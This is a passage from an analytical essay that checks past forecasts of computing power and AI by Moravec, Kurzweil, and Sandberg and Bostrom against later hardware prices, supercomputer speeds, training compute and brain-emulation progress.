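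Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that $1 million would buy 10^15 FLOP/s by 2023. For ordinary processors in 64-bit arithmetic, they were about a year too optimistic. Five hundred $2,000 PCs, each with a Ryzen 9 9950X, have a combined peak of 1.1 petaFLOP/s, and that chip came out in August 2024. Gaming cards reached that speed much sooner. In 2008, a thousand Radeon HD 4850s had a combined 32-bit peak of one petaFLOP/s and cost $199,000, leaving about $800,000 for the PCs to hold them. In 64-bit arithmetic, about 800 of AMD's two-chip cards from 2011 would have been enough, for $550,000 plus the PCs. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate over whether GPUs already provided a gigaFLOP/s for about $0.20, and add that using such chips could improve their estimates by several orders of magnitude.

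Moravec counted instructions, so it is unclear which number format he would have chosen. A program that looks for edges in a picture works with small whole numbers, so requiring 64-bit accuracy seems too strict. But he also wanted general-purpose speed. He rated Deep Blue's chess chips as equal to a computer running 3 trillion instructions per second, yet credited the machine with only a billion for general work. A GPU is much more flexible than a chess chip but still runs many programs below its peak speed. If the 16 cores of a Ryzen 9 9950X each finish four instructions per clock tick, the chip runs about 2.8 × 10^11 instructions per second, which is less than 1% of 10^14. This count can understate the chip's arithmetic speed, because one instruction can now do arithmetic on several numbers.

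Moravec's lag held up better than Kurzweil's. The PlayStation 5 came 17 years after the Virginia Tech cluster, and a desktop processor with the cluster's 64-bit speed will probably come 27 or 28 years after it. The 20-year lag in *Mind Children* falls between the two. Kurzweil predicted the supercomputer's date correctly but underestimated the lag. He expected 8 to 13 years, but 15 have already passed, and there is still no sign of when consumer hardware will match the supercomputer in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

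### Constant growth

Moravec thought progress was accelerating. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Kurzweil's chart shows a $1,000 computer going from 10^9 calculations per second in 2005 to 10^16 in 2025, a doubling every ten months. The speed per dollar of GPUs actually doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

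Moravec knew of warnings in newspapers and magazines in 1996 that progress in electronics might end in about a decade, partly because chips were getting too hot. He pointed out that engineers had made similar predictions in the 1970s and had been wrong. Chips did keep shrinking, but Dennard scaling ended about a decade after those warnings.

Assuming a high growth rate also makes other mistakes in a forecast look harmless. Kurzweil wrote that even if the brain needed a thousand times as much computing as he thought, the delay would be only about eight years. If computing speed grew 33% a year, the delay would be about 24 years.

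Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful, using a slower rate for ordinary computers and warning that limits on energy, cooling and space might hold back supercomputers. Still, their supercomputer trend implies a top speed of about 75 exaFLOP/s by June 2026, which is 34 times LineShine's speed.

### Constant budgets

Moravec priced the largest machines at $10 million in 1988 and at tens of millions ten years later. Governments have since spent far more. Carlsmith cites a budget of about $1 billion for Fugaku and its technology, and $600 million for each of the biggest American machines then planned. Higher spending makes supercomputer forecasts look better than they were, because a larger budget can make up for slower chips. It also lengthens the lag. If hardware improves by 33% a year, a budget of $600 million instead of $10 million adds about 14 years.

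The same assumption led Moravec to expect that AI would have to wait for cheap computers. He doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computers because one trained model can serve millions of users at once. Moravec partly anticipated this in the 1998 paper. He suggested that large computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in robots, would do the training, and that the company would then copy the result into every robot.

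### Speed and ability

Moravec believed AI programs improve as fast as researchers get better computers. The economist Robin Hanson challenged this in a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He asked whether, if speed was what mattered, we could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec maintained that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI", but he also said intelligence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

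Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005 and 10^16 in 2011, but human-level AI did not arrive at either date. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. Chatbots could do this in short tests by 2025, even though no $1,000 computer was then near 10^16 operations per second in any number format, so his date for passing the test may prove more accurate than his date for the hardware.

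One reason is that training a model takes far more computation than running it. A gaming card running a 27-billion-parameter model at 120 tokens per second does about 6.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, somewhat less than Moravec's first estimate for the brain. But a computer that matched his second estimate, 10^14, would need about 21,000 years to train GPT-5, going by Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute.

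Memory has also fallen short of Moravec's forecast. He assumed that computers would continue to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so his $1,000 machine of the 2020s would have 100 terabytes. A high-end PC with 128 gigabytes has about 1/800 of that.

Brain simulation is the clearest case in which hardware reached the forecast speed but the forecast ability did not follow. Sandberg and Bostrom described their dates as the earliest possible and treated scanning the brain as a separate problem, which has turned out to be the harder one. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations.

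*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* describes some progress since then, including worm models that reproduce specific behaviours and simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain. It lists memory capacity among the main hardware limits for simulating mammal brains. But *Press & Media*, a summary of the 2025 report, says the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a simulated human brain a few decades away, although Frontier reached 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022.
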